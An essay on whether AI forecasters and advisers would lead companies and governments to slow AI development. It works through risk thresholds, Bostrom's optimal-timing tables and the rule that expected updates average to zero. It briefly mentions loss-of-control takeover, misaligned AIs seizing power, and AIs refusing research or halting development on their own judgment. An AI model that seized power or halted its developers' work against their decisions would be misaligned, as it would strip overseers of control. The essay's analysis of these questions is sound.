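# Whether better analysis of AI risk would slow AI development

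## The hope that better analysis will slow AI down, and the objection to it

Many of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think that a more capable future system could cause a catastrophe. They most often discuss loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended, people can no longer stop them, and humanity ends up dead or without power over its future. Companies and governments might lower that risk by deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the development or release of more capable AI. *Restraint* covers all of these, from a company that holds back one model for a few months to a treaty that halts development worldwide.

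How much restraint makes sense depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is, and people disagree widely about that. *Risk analysis* means any organised attempt to estimate that likelihood, whether by polling forecasters, testing AI models for dangerous abilities or asking experts to review a developer's safety claims. *Epistemic tools* are software meant to help people reach more accurate beliefs. They include AI forecasters, which put probabilities on future events, and AI advisers, which a minister or chief executive could consult about a decision.

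Accurate beliefs are useful for all sorts of things. But some supporters of these tools hope for one result in particular: that companies and governments will look at what the tools report and choose to slow down. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Developing AI at the current pace is dangerous enough that slowing down would be better.
2. A good epistemic tool detects this and reports it.
3. The people who decide how fast to go believe the report.
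4. They do not want a catastrophe, so they slow down, and find some way to get their rivals to slow down as well.

This hope rests on a view about why a catastrophe would happen. Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), written for the research organisation Forethought, attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to "unforced errors". Finnveden argues that hardly anyone powerful wants AI to take over, but many powerful people underestimate the chance that it will. His probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if he could count on people having well-calibrated beliefs about that chance. That is a very large effect to expect from a change in belief, and it depends on most of the mistakes being underestimates.

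### Four versions of the hope

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most developed framework for this hope in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He names three "security factors" on which the outcome depends. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development "when doing so is necessary for maintaining safety".

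A simple model connects safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, restraint holds the frontier back, and the developer uses risk evaluation to measure how close the frontier is to the limit of the range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where parts of the floor are covered in a slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

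Carlsmith proposes using AI labour on all three factors, because AI will also be speeding up AI research, and safety work that relied on human labour alone would fall behind. The proposal singles out forecasting, where checking predictions against what happened gives a concrete, numerical signal for both training and judging an AI forecaster. On this account, such forecasts can promote caution by helping developers understand what will follow if they build or release a particular system. Carlsmith also suggests there may be a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve the three factors radically but still unable to disempower humanity. A slowdown at that point would achieve more than an earlier one, since AI could do much of the safety work in the time gained. Carlsmith leaves open whether any such period will exist, or last long enough to use.

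Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make a more practical proposal in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They want people to build particular AI tools sooner than the market would. Some are epistemic tools, such as AI forecasters whose strong track records could bring the expectations of opposing parties closer together. Others help people coordinate. An AI negotiator could search for deals that both sides prefer to racing, and an AI arms inspector could check compliance with a treaty without leaking what it saw. Their example of a hard coordination problem is going slowly enough to be justifiably confident that AI is safe when local incentives push everyone to hurry. So on their account, people need more than knowledge of the danger. One attraction of the plan is that anyone can start building a helpful tool alone, whereas delaying a harmful one may require wide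 agreement. They also think that speeding up a protective capability by a few months could matter if it then arrives before the dangerous capability it counters.

*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI and philosophy, gives AI systems themselves a larger role. Dai is concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own more capable successors. Dai suggests that if AIs became competent enough at strategy, they might realise that this process is too dangerous for them to manage, and might then persuade or help humans to bring about a pause. Dai distinguishes this from AIs simply refusing to do the research. A company would treat a refusal as a fault and train it away, while an AI that argues its case to people is acting as an adviser. The plan suits someone who is fairly confident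 that AIs of about human level will share our aims but is worried about their successors. Dai points out that if the human-level AIs don't share our aims, better strategy would make it easier for them to seize power.

Ben Goldhaber, who has written a series of posts about AI advisers, builds on Dai. In *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Goldhaber imagines AI systems that do policy analysis for decision-makers across society, running simulations and mapping where each choice leads. These systems would warn of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI, much as a ship's navigation system would tell the crew not to go over a waterfall. An earlier post, *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, describes how the advice would spread if nearly everyone had a trustworthy adviser and knew that everyone else had one too. People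 would then expect one another to reach similar conclusions, and a large majority could come out against racing at about the same time.

AI companies have raised the idea too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how much AI already speeds up AI research and considers a future in which AI systems build their successors. It suggests that the models, such as Anthropic's Claude, might find new ways to keep those successors safe, or might be "sufficiently wise to halt development if not".

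### The objection

The objection applies even if the tools work as well as anyone could wish. That is a generous assumption, since Forethought's *AI for epistemics* (2026) finds it about as plausible that AI will make collective reasoning much worse as that it will make it much better. The objection uses two terms. The *true risk* is, roughly, the best estimate of the chance of catastrophe that the evidence allows. The *threshold* is the level of risk above which slowing down is better than going ahead, given the drawbacks and benefits of delay.

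The objection is that an accurate tool will support restraint only if the true risk is above the threshold. If the risk is below it, the tool's results will be an argument for going ahead, and perhaps for lifting restrictions already in place. Anyone who counts on accurate tools to produce restraint is therefore assuming that the risk is above the threshold, which is what the tools were supposed to help determine.

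Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the true risk is above the threshold should expect a 70% chance that a perfectly accurate tool's results will support restraint, and a 30% chance that they will support going ahead. They could be sure the results would support restraint only if they were already sure that the risk was above the threshold.

The proposals make the warning conditional on the danger being real. The central sentence of the "offramp" post begins "If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is a likely outcome in the world", then says that the systems would notice this and advise against it. Goldhaber's earlier post says more explicitly that advisers would warn against an intelligence explosion "if and only if this is in fact a real danger". Goldhaber also denies that wise advisers would necessarily favour a halt, and insists that nobody should build them to promote a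 chosen policy, because people would then have no reason to trust them. The imagery is less careful than the argument because it implies that the danger is real. A driver looks for an offramp after deciding that the road leads somewhere bad, and the river in the story has a waterfall.

Much the same applies to the other examples. Dai's AIs "realize" that self-improvement is too dangerous, which presupposes that it is. Anthropic's models halt development when they have failed to find a safe way forward. Carlsmith's flashlight can show a clean floor as readily as slime, and an expedition that sees a clean floor can walk faster. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) supports building the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence shows a need for it, but warns that learning more could also tip the balance against the available forms of restraint, even while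 a significant risk remains.

The objection weakens this hope less than it may first seem to, because it gives no reason to think the risk is low. Someone with independent grounds for thinking the risk is high, such as Finnveden's judgement that powerful people underestimate it, can consistently expect good tools to encourage caution. But that expectation then depends on those grounds, which need their own defence. It is fair to ask such a person what they would do if a tool they had trusted produced an estimate of one in a thousand.

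People who are undecided about the risk can also answer the objection. Companies are already developing AI about as fast as they can, so a reassuring report might change little, while an alarming one might change a great deal. On balance, better tools could therefore add to restraint even if nobody knows in advance what they will show. This argument seems right, but it is weaker where restrictions already exist or are on their way, because a reassuring report could then lead people to loosen them.

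### What "true risk" can mean

The objection relies heavily on the idea that an AI catastrophe has a true probability, and it is not obvious that it does. A casino can treat the true probability of a zero at roulette as the share of spins that land on zero in the long run. But an AI catastrophe happens at most once, and nobody can rerun the century to see how often it occurs. The outcome also can't settle whether a forecaster who said 10% or one who said 40% was right, because both forecasts allow for either outcome.

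The true risk can be defined as the probability of catastrophe, under a stated policy, that a well-calibrated analyst with all obtainable evidence would give. An analyst is well calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely happen. Observers can check this on questions that resolve within months or years, but not on the question of catastrophe.

The step from those questions to this one is a weakness. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) lists very long-run forecasts among the areas where a right answer exists but is hard to obtain, so it is unclear how to train a system to make them or how to grade its work. Finnveden made a related point in Forethought's 2024 essay, that it is easier to measure whether someone has developed a powerful technology than whether they have correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe.

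The word "obtainable" also matters in the definition. Somebody who knew the whole future would give a probability of either zero or one, which doesn't help a person deciding now. Calibration alone is not enough, because a lazy analyst who gives the same average figure for every question of a certain type can be perfectly calibrated. Even with all the evidence in hand, two careful analysts might start from different assumptions and reach different probabilities, so it may be better to treat the true risk as a range than as a point. The objection still holds if that range can lie mostly above or mostly below the threshold.

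Then there is the phrase "under a stated policy". Carlsmith separates how hard the problem of AI safety is, which nature fixes, from how competently civilisation responds, which is partly up to us. The overall risk combines the two, summing over every way the problem might turn out:

P(catastrophe, given the policy) = Σ P(problem) × P(catastrophe, given that problem and the policy)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance the problem is hard and a 70% chance it is easy. Suppose also that if developers race, a catastrophe follows in 80% of hard cases and 5% of easy ones. The risk is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 27.5%. If going slowly cuts those rates to 30% and 2%, the risk falls to 10.4%. The difference comes from the developers' pace, since the difficulty of the problem and the analyst's knowledge of it are the same in both calculations.

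Carlsmith gives an example with two rival countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. "The risk from AI" in this example therefore depends on what the two countries do. The argument for slowing down comes from the drop from 50% to 10%, not from the 50% alone. If the risk dropped only to 49%, the same 50% figure would support very little delay.

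Stating the policy behind a forecast also solves a problem with forecasts that change what they predict. Suppose a trusted forecaster announces a 50% chance of extinction, both countries slow down in alarm, and the chance falls to 10%. The forecast then looks exaggerated, though it was correct for the course the countries were on. Giving one probability for rushing and another for going slowly avoids this confusion. Forethought expects forecasts that affect their own outcomes to become a serious issue only once people trust AI forecasters a great deal.

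### Three claims that are easily confused

People who discuss epistemic tools can conflate the claims that better analysis is good, that it will produce restraint, and that restraint is right. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

Better analysis is useful even if the true risk is low, because it spares people a pointless delay. The more serious doubt is about how to get such analysis from AI. In a comment under Goldhaber's post, Dai observes that AI systems learn from far more data than humans need, so they become superhuman at games, mathematics and coding while lagging in fields such as philosophy and long-range strategy, where data and feedback are scarce. If the only cure is to make AI learn as efficiently as people do, then building wise advisers would speed up the development they are meant to advise on. Goldhaber answers that developers could collect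 data on good reasoning in these fields, or arrange existing models into larger systems that reason better than any one of them. The second approach seems more likely to work, though there is little evidence for either yet.

Whether better analysis slows AI development depends on how people and institutions respond, so the hope can fail even when the risk is high and the tools measure it correctly. A commenter on Dai's essay objects that plenty of people already see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the ability to coordinate the world. Another commenter, on Carlsmith's essay, asks who does the risk evaluation, how it reaches the people who decide, and why they would act on it. Anthropic, for example, thinks that having more time would probably be good, and expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But a training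 run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The systems needed to verify a pause do not exist, and a better forecast of the risk would not create them.

In some situations, though, the obstacle is what people believe about the danger. Carlsmith's two countries face a stag hunt: each does best to go slowly if the other will, and may do best to rush if the other rushes. If one of them thinks the danger is imaginary, it will rush whatever the other does, and they won't cooperate. In that case, an analysis that both countries trusted could change the outcome, provided the danger was real.

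The claim that restraint is right is a judgement about what ought to happen, and it too can be true or false independently of the other claims. Restraint may be right even if no analysis ever persuades anyone of it. Even when the risk is high, restraint may be wrong if slowing down merely lets the least cautious developers catch up, which Anthropic gives as one way a slowdown could leave everyone less safe. A person can also consistently believe that restraint is right and better analysis is good, yet expect the analysis to change almost nothing because the people who would have to act on it are waiting for one another.

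## How high the risk must be before slowing down is worth it

A 1% chance of death would be far too high for a flight but quite good for an operation that a patient needs to survive the year. Similarly, whether a 1% or 10% chance of an AI catastrophe is too high depends on how much safer waiting would make AI and how much harm waiting would do. That harm includes deaths and disasters from other causes in the meantime, some of which advanced AI might have prevented.

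### A formula for the threshold

A simple model puts these considerations together. It treats the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) as a single launch, and the aim is to pick the launch date that gives civilisation the best chance of getting through. That takes three numbers:

- p0 is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today.
- k is the rate at which safety work lowers that risk. If k is 10% a year, the risk falls by about a tenth of its current level each year, so that after t years it is p(t) = p0 × e^(−kt).
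- m is the *background hazard*, the yearly chance of disaster from causes other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. It continues during a delay.

The model assumes that a successful launch ends the background hazard, since safe superintelligence could help to prevent those other disasters. The chance of getting through is then the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well:

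S(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting a little longer raises the second factor and lowers the first. At any moment, waiting reduces the launch risk at a rate of k × p a year. It costs m a year, but only in the cases where the launch would have gone well, because an earlier disaster makes no difference to a civilisation that its own AI would have destroyed anyway. So waiting is worth it as long as k × p is greater than m × (1 − p). The two are equal when the risk is

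p* = m / (m + k)

If today's risk, p0, is above the threshold p*, the best plan is to wait until it has fallen to p*, which takes (1/k) × ln(p0/p*) years. Otherwise, the best plan is to launch now.

Suppose that m is 0.1% a year, which is roughly a 10% chance of disaster per century, and that k is 10%. The threshold is then about 1%. A starting risk of 20% justifies about 30 years of delay, which raises the chance of getting through from 80% to 96%. Waiting only ten years would raise it to about 92%, so someone who accepts the model could choose a much shorter delay and still get nearly three-quarters of the gain. A starting risk of 0.5% is below the threshold, so it justifies no delay.

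Faster safety work makes a short delay worthwhile at lower risks and shortens the long delays that high risks justify. With k at 50%, the threshold drops to about 0.2%. A starting risk of 0.5% now justifies nearly two years of delay, because safety work progresses so much each year. A starting risk of 20% justifies about nine years instead of 30, because the work is finished sooner.

When k is close to zero, delay achieves almost nothing even if the risk is high. With k at 0.01% a year, ten years of waiting would reduce a 50% risk to 49.95%, while exposing civilisation to a 1% chance of some other disaster. Launching is still the better choice in the model, because the only aim is to maximise the chance of eventually getting through. The model leaves out the value of life before the launch, which would last a thousand years on average at a hazard of 0.1% a year if nobody launched. Anyone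 who values those centuries could reasonably prefer never to launch. But that is an argument for giving up superintelligence, or for waiting until somebody finds a completely different approach to safety. It doesn't support a pause of a few years, which would barely reduce the risk.

So, as with Carlsmith's two rival countries, a decision-maker needs to know both how high the risk is and how far delay would lower it. The model is also crude in other ways, such as leaving out rival developers who carry on regardless and the possibility that developers would learn by waiting how high the risk is. Of the model's numbers, m varies most from one author to another, because it depends on whose survival the author wants to protect.

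### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence did much to draw attention to AI risk, so many readers were surprised when his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, found that launching early is often best even when the risk is high. The paper considers only the interests of people who are already alive. For them, Bostrom argues, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously, which superintelligence might make possible.

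The first calculation is a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average person about 40 more years of life. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

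(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The more useful calculation allows for delay. Bostrom assumes a constant yearly death rate of one in 40 before the launch and one in 1,400 after a successful one. The threshold has nearly the same form as before, (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k), where m0 and m1 are the death rates before and after the launch and k is the yearly rate at which the risk falls. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%, roughly 20 times the threshold for the survival of civilisation. The table gives some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first with all years of life counting equally and then with future years discounted at 3% a year.

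| Yearly fall in risk | Discount rate | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| None | 3% | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 1% | 3% | Launch now | Launch now | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
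| 10% | None | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 10% | 3% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | None | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits are worthwhile when the risk is high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a few years are enough, and if it doesn't fall at all, waiting only means that more people die in the meantime.

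Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. Discounting favours caution because it removes most of the value of living to 1,400 but has little effect on the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would also destroy. If safety work makes no progress, discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%, so the best choice at a risk of 50% changes from "launch now" to "never launch". If the risk halves each year, discounting makes little difference.

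Two other adjustments change the best delay in opposite directions. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year and the 3% discount, the best delay drops from 11.3 years to 6.7 if life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. It goes back up to 8.4 if each extra year is also worth somewhat less to a person who already has many. People who are old, ill or very poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

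Bostrom's analysis still favours a pause in some cases. Safety researchers can learn much more once they have the actual system to study, so in a more detailed version of his model the risk falls fastest just after developers have built the system and before they deploy it widely. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before wide deployment, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Waiting 50 years to launch might make sense if people became confident that a medical breakthrough would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, because most people now alive could then expect to live to see the launch. Bostrom also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

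### Objections to counting only existing people

Many critics object to leaving out future generations. Carlsmith calls it "a morally glaring omission". In the online discussion of the paper, Oliver Habryka compares it to advising someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't mind killing other people to do so. He adds that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled the whole human future on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had.

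Another objection is that the calculation misdescribes even the people it counts. Jan Kulveit points out in the same discussion that ordinary people want things besides a long and pleasant life. They want their children to do well and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström similarly suspects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000.

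In his replies, Bostrom concedes that he would not endorse the perspective as correct all things considered. But he thinks it may deserve some weight within a more complicated view, and that it helps to work out what each component implies before combining them. He has analysed the interests of future generations in earlier papers. He also argues that, in practice, governments do far more for existing citizens than for all the people who might live in future ages. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on the comforts of the present population, and they leave their successors large debts. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked about human extinction in the most straightforward way did not rate it as uniquely bad.

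Habryka makes the good point in reply that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all. If everyone became infertile but still lived out a happy life, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe, even though nobody alive would die any sooner.

A little concern for future generations changes the results a great deal. A reader who rebuilt the model assumed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for all later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay then rises from eight months to 11 years. People now alive would still expect to live about 1,000 years, down from 1,120. Under the same assumption, the best delay is at least four years in every case where Bostrom's undiscounted table recommended an immediate launch. This seems to me the strongest reason to doubt that the short delays are much of a guide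 to policy, because hardly anyone cares only about people now alive.

Another reader points to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the first calculation would also justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, even though it would leave survivors who could have descendants, while a 97% chance of extinction would probably leave nobody. Bostrom replies that the calculation shows only what would raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis would be highly misleading. He adds that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same.

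Häggström also complains that the paper contains nothing about consent, and thinks that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble. A risk threshold can't answer this objection, because the objection concerns who may take the risk. Even if launching at a 15% risk would raise everyone's life expectancy, that wouldn't entitle a company to decide for everyone, just as good odds don't entitle a surgeon to operate on an unwilling patient.

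### Carlsmith's break-even

Carlsmith asks how much a year of delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worth it. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worth it to someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, the reduction must be at least 1 percentage point.

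As in the formula, this compares k × p with the background hazard. If a year's delay cuts the risk by a tenth, a 20% risk falls by 2 percentage points, which is more than enough to justify the delay, both for civilisation and for the people now alive. A 5% risk falls by half a point, which is enough for civilisation but not for the people now alive. A 1% risk falls by a tenth of a point, which only just offsets the background hazard for civilisation.

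Carlsmith's death rate also points to a weakness in Bostrom's model, which exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to roughly 0.8% of the population a year, but the model uses 2.5%. That rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but only by spreading deaths evenly over time, when most people now alive will die decades from now. With 0.75% in Bostrom's formula, and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the threshold drops from about 19% to about 6%, and the best delay for a 20% risk rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, because this group's death rate rises as its members age, but it would still be years. So even someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to wait than the table suggests.

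Carlsmith thinks slowing down should quite easily beat the break-even for some years, though perhaps not for decades, and expects that a wise and well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for at least several years. The main doubt is whether the world would become more dangerous during the pause. For example, existing AI could make biological weapons easier to create, and defences might not keep up. But the years just after a successful launch may also be dangerous, in which case launching early saves less than the model assumes.

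Carlsmith also warns people who favour restraint against assuming that a 1% risk is enough to justify a pause. Some of them talk as though a pause would be worthwhile at 1% or even less, however slowly safety improves, and some would lift it only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. These standards can be too strict even for someone who cares only about the survival of civilisation. Suppose the risk is 1% and falls by about a tenth each year, and a government waits until it reaches 0.01%. That would take 46 years. If the risk of some other disaster to civilisation is 0.1% a year, there would be about a 4.5% chance of one during the wait, which would remove only one percentage point of risk from AI.

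### Economic growth and the price of safety

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a different trade-off, in which the main benefit of AI is income, and asks when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. According to a summary of his lecture at Markus' Academy (2023), a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best overall outcome for society, chooses whether to use AI given its risks and rewards. The Digital Speaker reports an example in which AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. After 40 years, people are about 50 times richer, and the total chance of catastrophe is about one in three. Under some assumptions, people would accept that trade-off.

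The assumption that matters most is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Let g be the growth rate and δ the yearly risk. Another year of AI raises income by a proportion g but carries a chance δ of losing everything, so the planner should stop once a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, which is ten in this example. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being (economists call this log utility), and a year of life starts out worth six years of consumption, the planner stops after 40 years of growth. With the same growth rate and yearly risk, suppose instead that well-being levels off faster, so that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who is twice as rich, rather than half as much. The planner then stops after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

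Bostrom notes in a survey of earlier models that Jones's planner will tolerate much more total risk if AI also reduces deaths. Someone who is already rich has little use for more money but still wants to go on living. In these models, the risk from each year of using AI stays constant, so they can't show what safety work during a pause would achieve. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses and growth from sources other than AI. Houlden's original code contained an error, and in the corrected version the best pause length is above zero in some cases.

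*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates how much a society should spend on making AI safer. It starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, if the spending actually reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios that Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. In a summary of the results, the investment writer Joachim Klement gives a figure of 29.5% of GDP for the case in which people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

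These sums matter because spending on safety, which raises k in the formula, can lower the risk without a delay. A *low-risk finding* is a forecast, test result or review that puts the risk below the threshold for slowing down. Such a finding might put the risk at 1%, which would justify little or no delay on most of the assumptions above. But a 1% risk of killing everyone would still justify spending far more on safety than any government has spent.

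### The same estimate under different values

Suppose that everyone trusts the same analysis, and that it shows a risk that will fall by about a tenth each year. What they should do still depends on what they care about:

| What the decision-maker counts | Background hazard | Threshold | Best delay if the risk is 5% | Best delay if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of civilisation | 0.1% | 1% | 16 years | 30 years |
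| Life-years of people now alive, at today's death rate | 0.75% | 6% | None | 11 years |
| Life-years of people now alive, at Bostrom's assumed rate | 2.5% | 19% | None | 8 months |

At a 5% risk, a person who wants civilisation to survive has an argument for a 16-year delay, while a person who wants people now alive to live as long as possible has an argument for launching at once, even if the two agree about every fact. More accurate forecasts would not resolve their disagreement unless they moved the estimated risk above about 6% or below 1%.

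Few governments would follow the first row strictly. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that a prominent argument for protecting future generations also implies reducing existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and they conclude that democratic governments can't base policy on it. They recommend standard cost-benefit analysis instead, and argue that it already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. A government that took this advice would probably have a threshold between those in the first and second rows. If the risk fell by a tenth each year, a 20% risk would justify waiting for years under either row. If it fell by only 0.1% a year, the thresholds would be about 50% and 79%, and a 20% risk would justify no delay under either.

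## Which way better evidence should be expected to move opinion

People with the same values can still disagree about the facts, and supporters of epistemic tools often expect better evidence to settle that disagreement in favour of caution. Probability theory limits how anyone can consistently expect new evidence to change beliefs, and the limits differ for their own beliefs and other people's.

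An example with two possible worlds shows most of this. In the high-risk world, the chance of an AI catastrophe on the current course is 30%. In the low-risk world, it is 0.5%. A worried person gives the high-risk world a probability of 0.8, so their overall estimate of the risk is about 24%. A sceptic gives it a probability of 0.1, for an overall estimate of about 3.5%. Both consult a tool that reports either "high risk" or "low risk" and is right 80% of the time in either world.

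A person's *prior* is their probability for a claim before they see a piece of evidence, and their *posterior* is their probability for it afterwards. To find the sceptic's posterior after a "high risk" report, compare the two ways in which that report could come about. The sceptic gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to a correct warning and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to a false alarm. So if a warning comes, the sceptic should think it correct with probability 0.08 / 0.26, or 0.31. The same method, Bayes' rule, gives the other posteriors for the high-risk world:

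| | Prior | Posterior after "high risk" | Posterior after "low risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Sceptic | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

### Why the average posterior equals the prior

Before seeing the report, the sceptic gives "high risk" a probability of 0.26 and "low risk" a probability of 0.74. The sceptic's average posterior is therefore 0.26 × 0.31 + 0.74 × 0.03, which comes to 0.10, exactly where the sceptic started. The same is true for any claim H and any evidence E:

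P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the prior and the right side is the average posterior. If people expected some evidence, on average, to make them more confident, they would already have a reason to be more confident. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* concludes that people can look for evidence to test a theory, but not to confirm it. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule covers the next 100 billion observations as well as the next one.

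The rule applies to the average change in opinion, and people can often predict the most likely direction. An example from Metodiev and colleagues amounts to tossing a coin that may be fair or may have an unknown bias. An analyst starts undecided and sees five heads in a row, which raises the probability of a bias to 0.84. Another head, which has a probability of about 0.80, would raise it to 0.90. A tail would lower it to 0.60. So the analyst will probably become a little more confident, but the smaller chance of a larger fall makes the expected change zero.

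Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applies the rule to people who become much more worried whenever a better AI model comes out. If they expected the model to be about that good, they should have been about that worried beforehand. The rule also means that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability of catastrophe will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. A larger chance would put the average of their possible future probabilities above their current one, even if the probability fell to zero in every other case.

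Carlsmith admits that he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it, a change he should have thought less than 50% likely. He had also put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving by 2070 at 65%. Together, the 5% and 65% estimates implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once such systems existed, and on reflection he expected to be more frightened than that.

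Some people who think the risk is low can still expect to grow more worried for a while. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which you are in a boat and are 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will pass a sign saying so after a mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is 8%, and there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% when no sign appears. Somebody who thinks very advanced AI will probably arrive, and will probably turn out fine, may be in a similar position. Their worry should rise gradually as the AI gets closer. If their estimate of the risk jumps to 50%, either they have learned something surprising or their earlier estimate was a mistake.

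People also break the rule when they count every possible result as support for the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who wrote about witch trials in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly pretend to be virtuous. Carlsmith recalls someone worried about AI who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That is inconsistent, because if a failed safety test would raise someone's estimate of the risk, a passed test has to lower it, though perhaps only slightly.

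### Why evidence favours the truth on average

The sceptic's average of 0.10 covers both possible worlds. If the high-risk world is the real one, the tool reports "high risk" 80% of the time, so the sceptic's belief in that world rises to about 0.25 on average. If the low-risk world is real, the same belief falls to about 0.08 on average. The sceptic can therefore expect to move towards the truth, but can't know in advance whether their estimate will rise or fall.

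Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that this holds in general. A person's expected posterior on whatever is true is at least as high as their prior, and it is strictly higher unless the evidence is useless. This is because a report multiplies the person's probability for the true state by a ratio r, which is the chance of the report if that state is true, divided by the chance that the person gave the report overall. Under the person's own expectations, r averages 1. But in the true state, reports with a high r turn up more often than the person expected, and those with a low r less often, so the average is above 1. For the sceptic in the high-risk world, r is about 3.1 for a warning and 0.27 for a reassurance. Warnings come 80% of the time in that world, so r averages 2.5, which raises the sceptic's probability of high risk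 from 0.10 to 0.25 on average.

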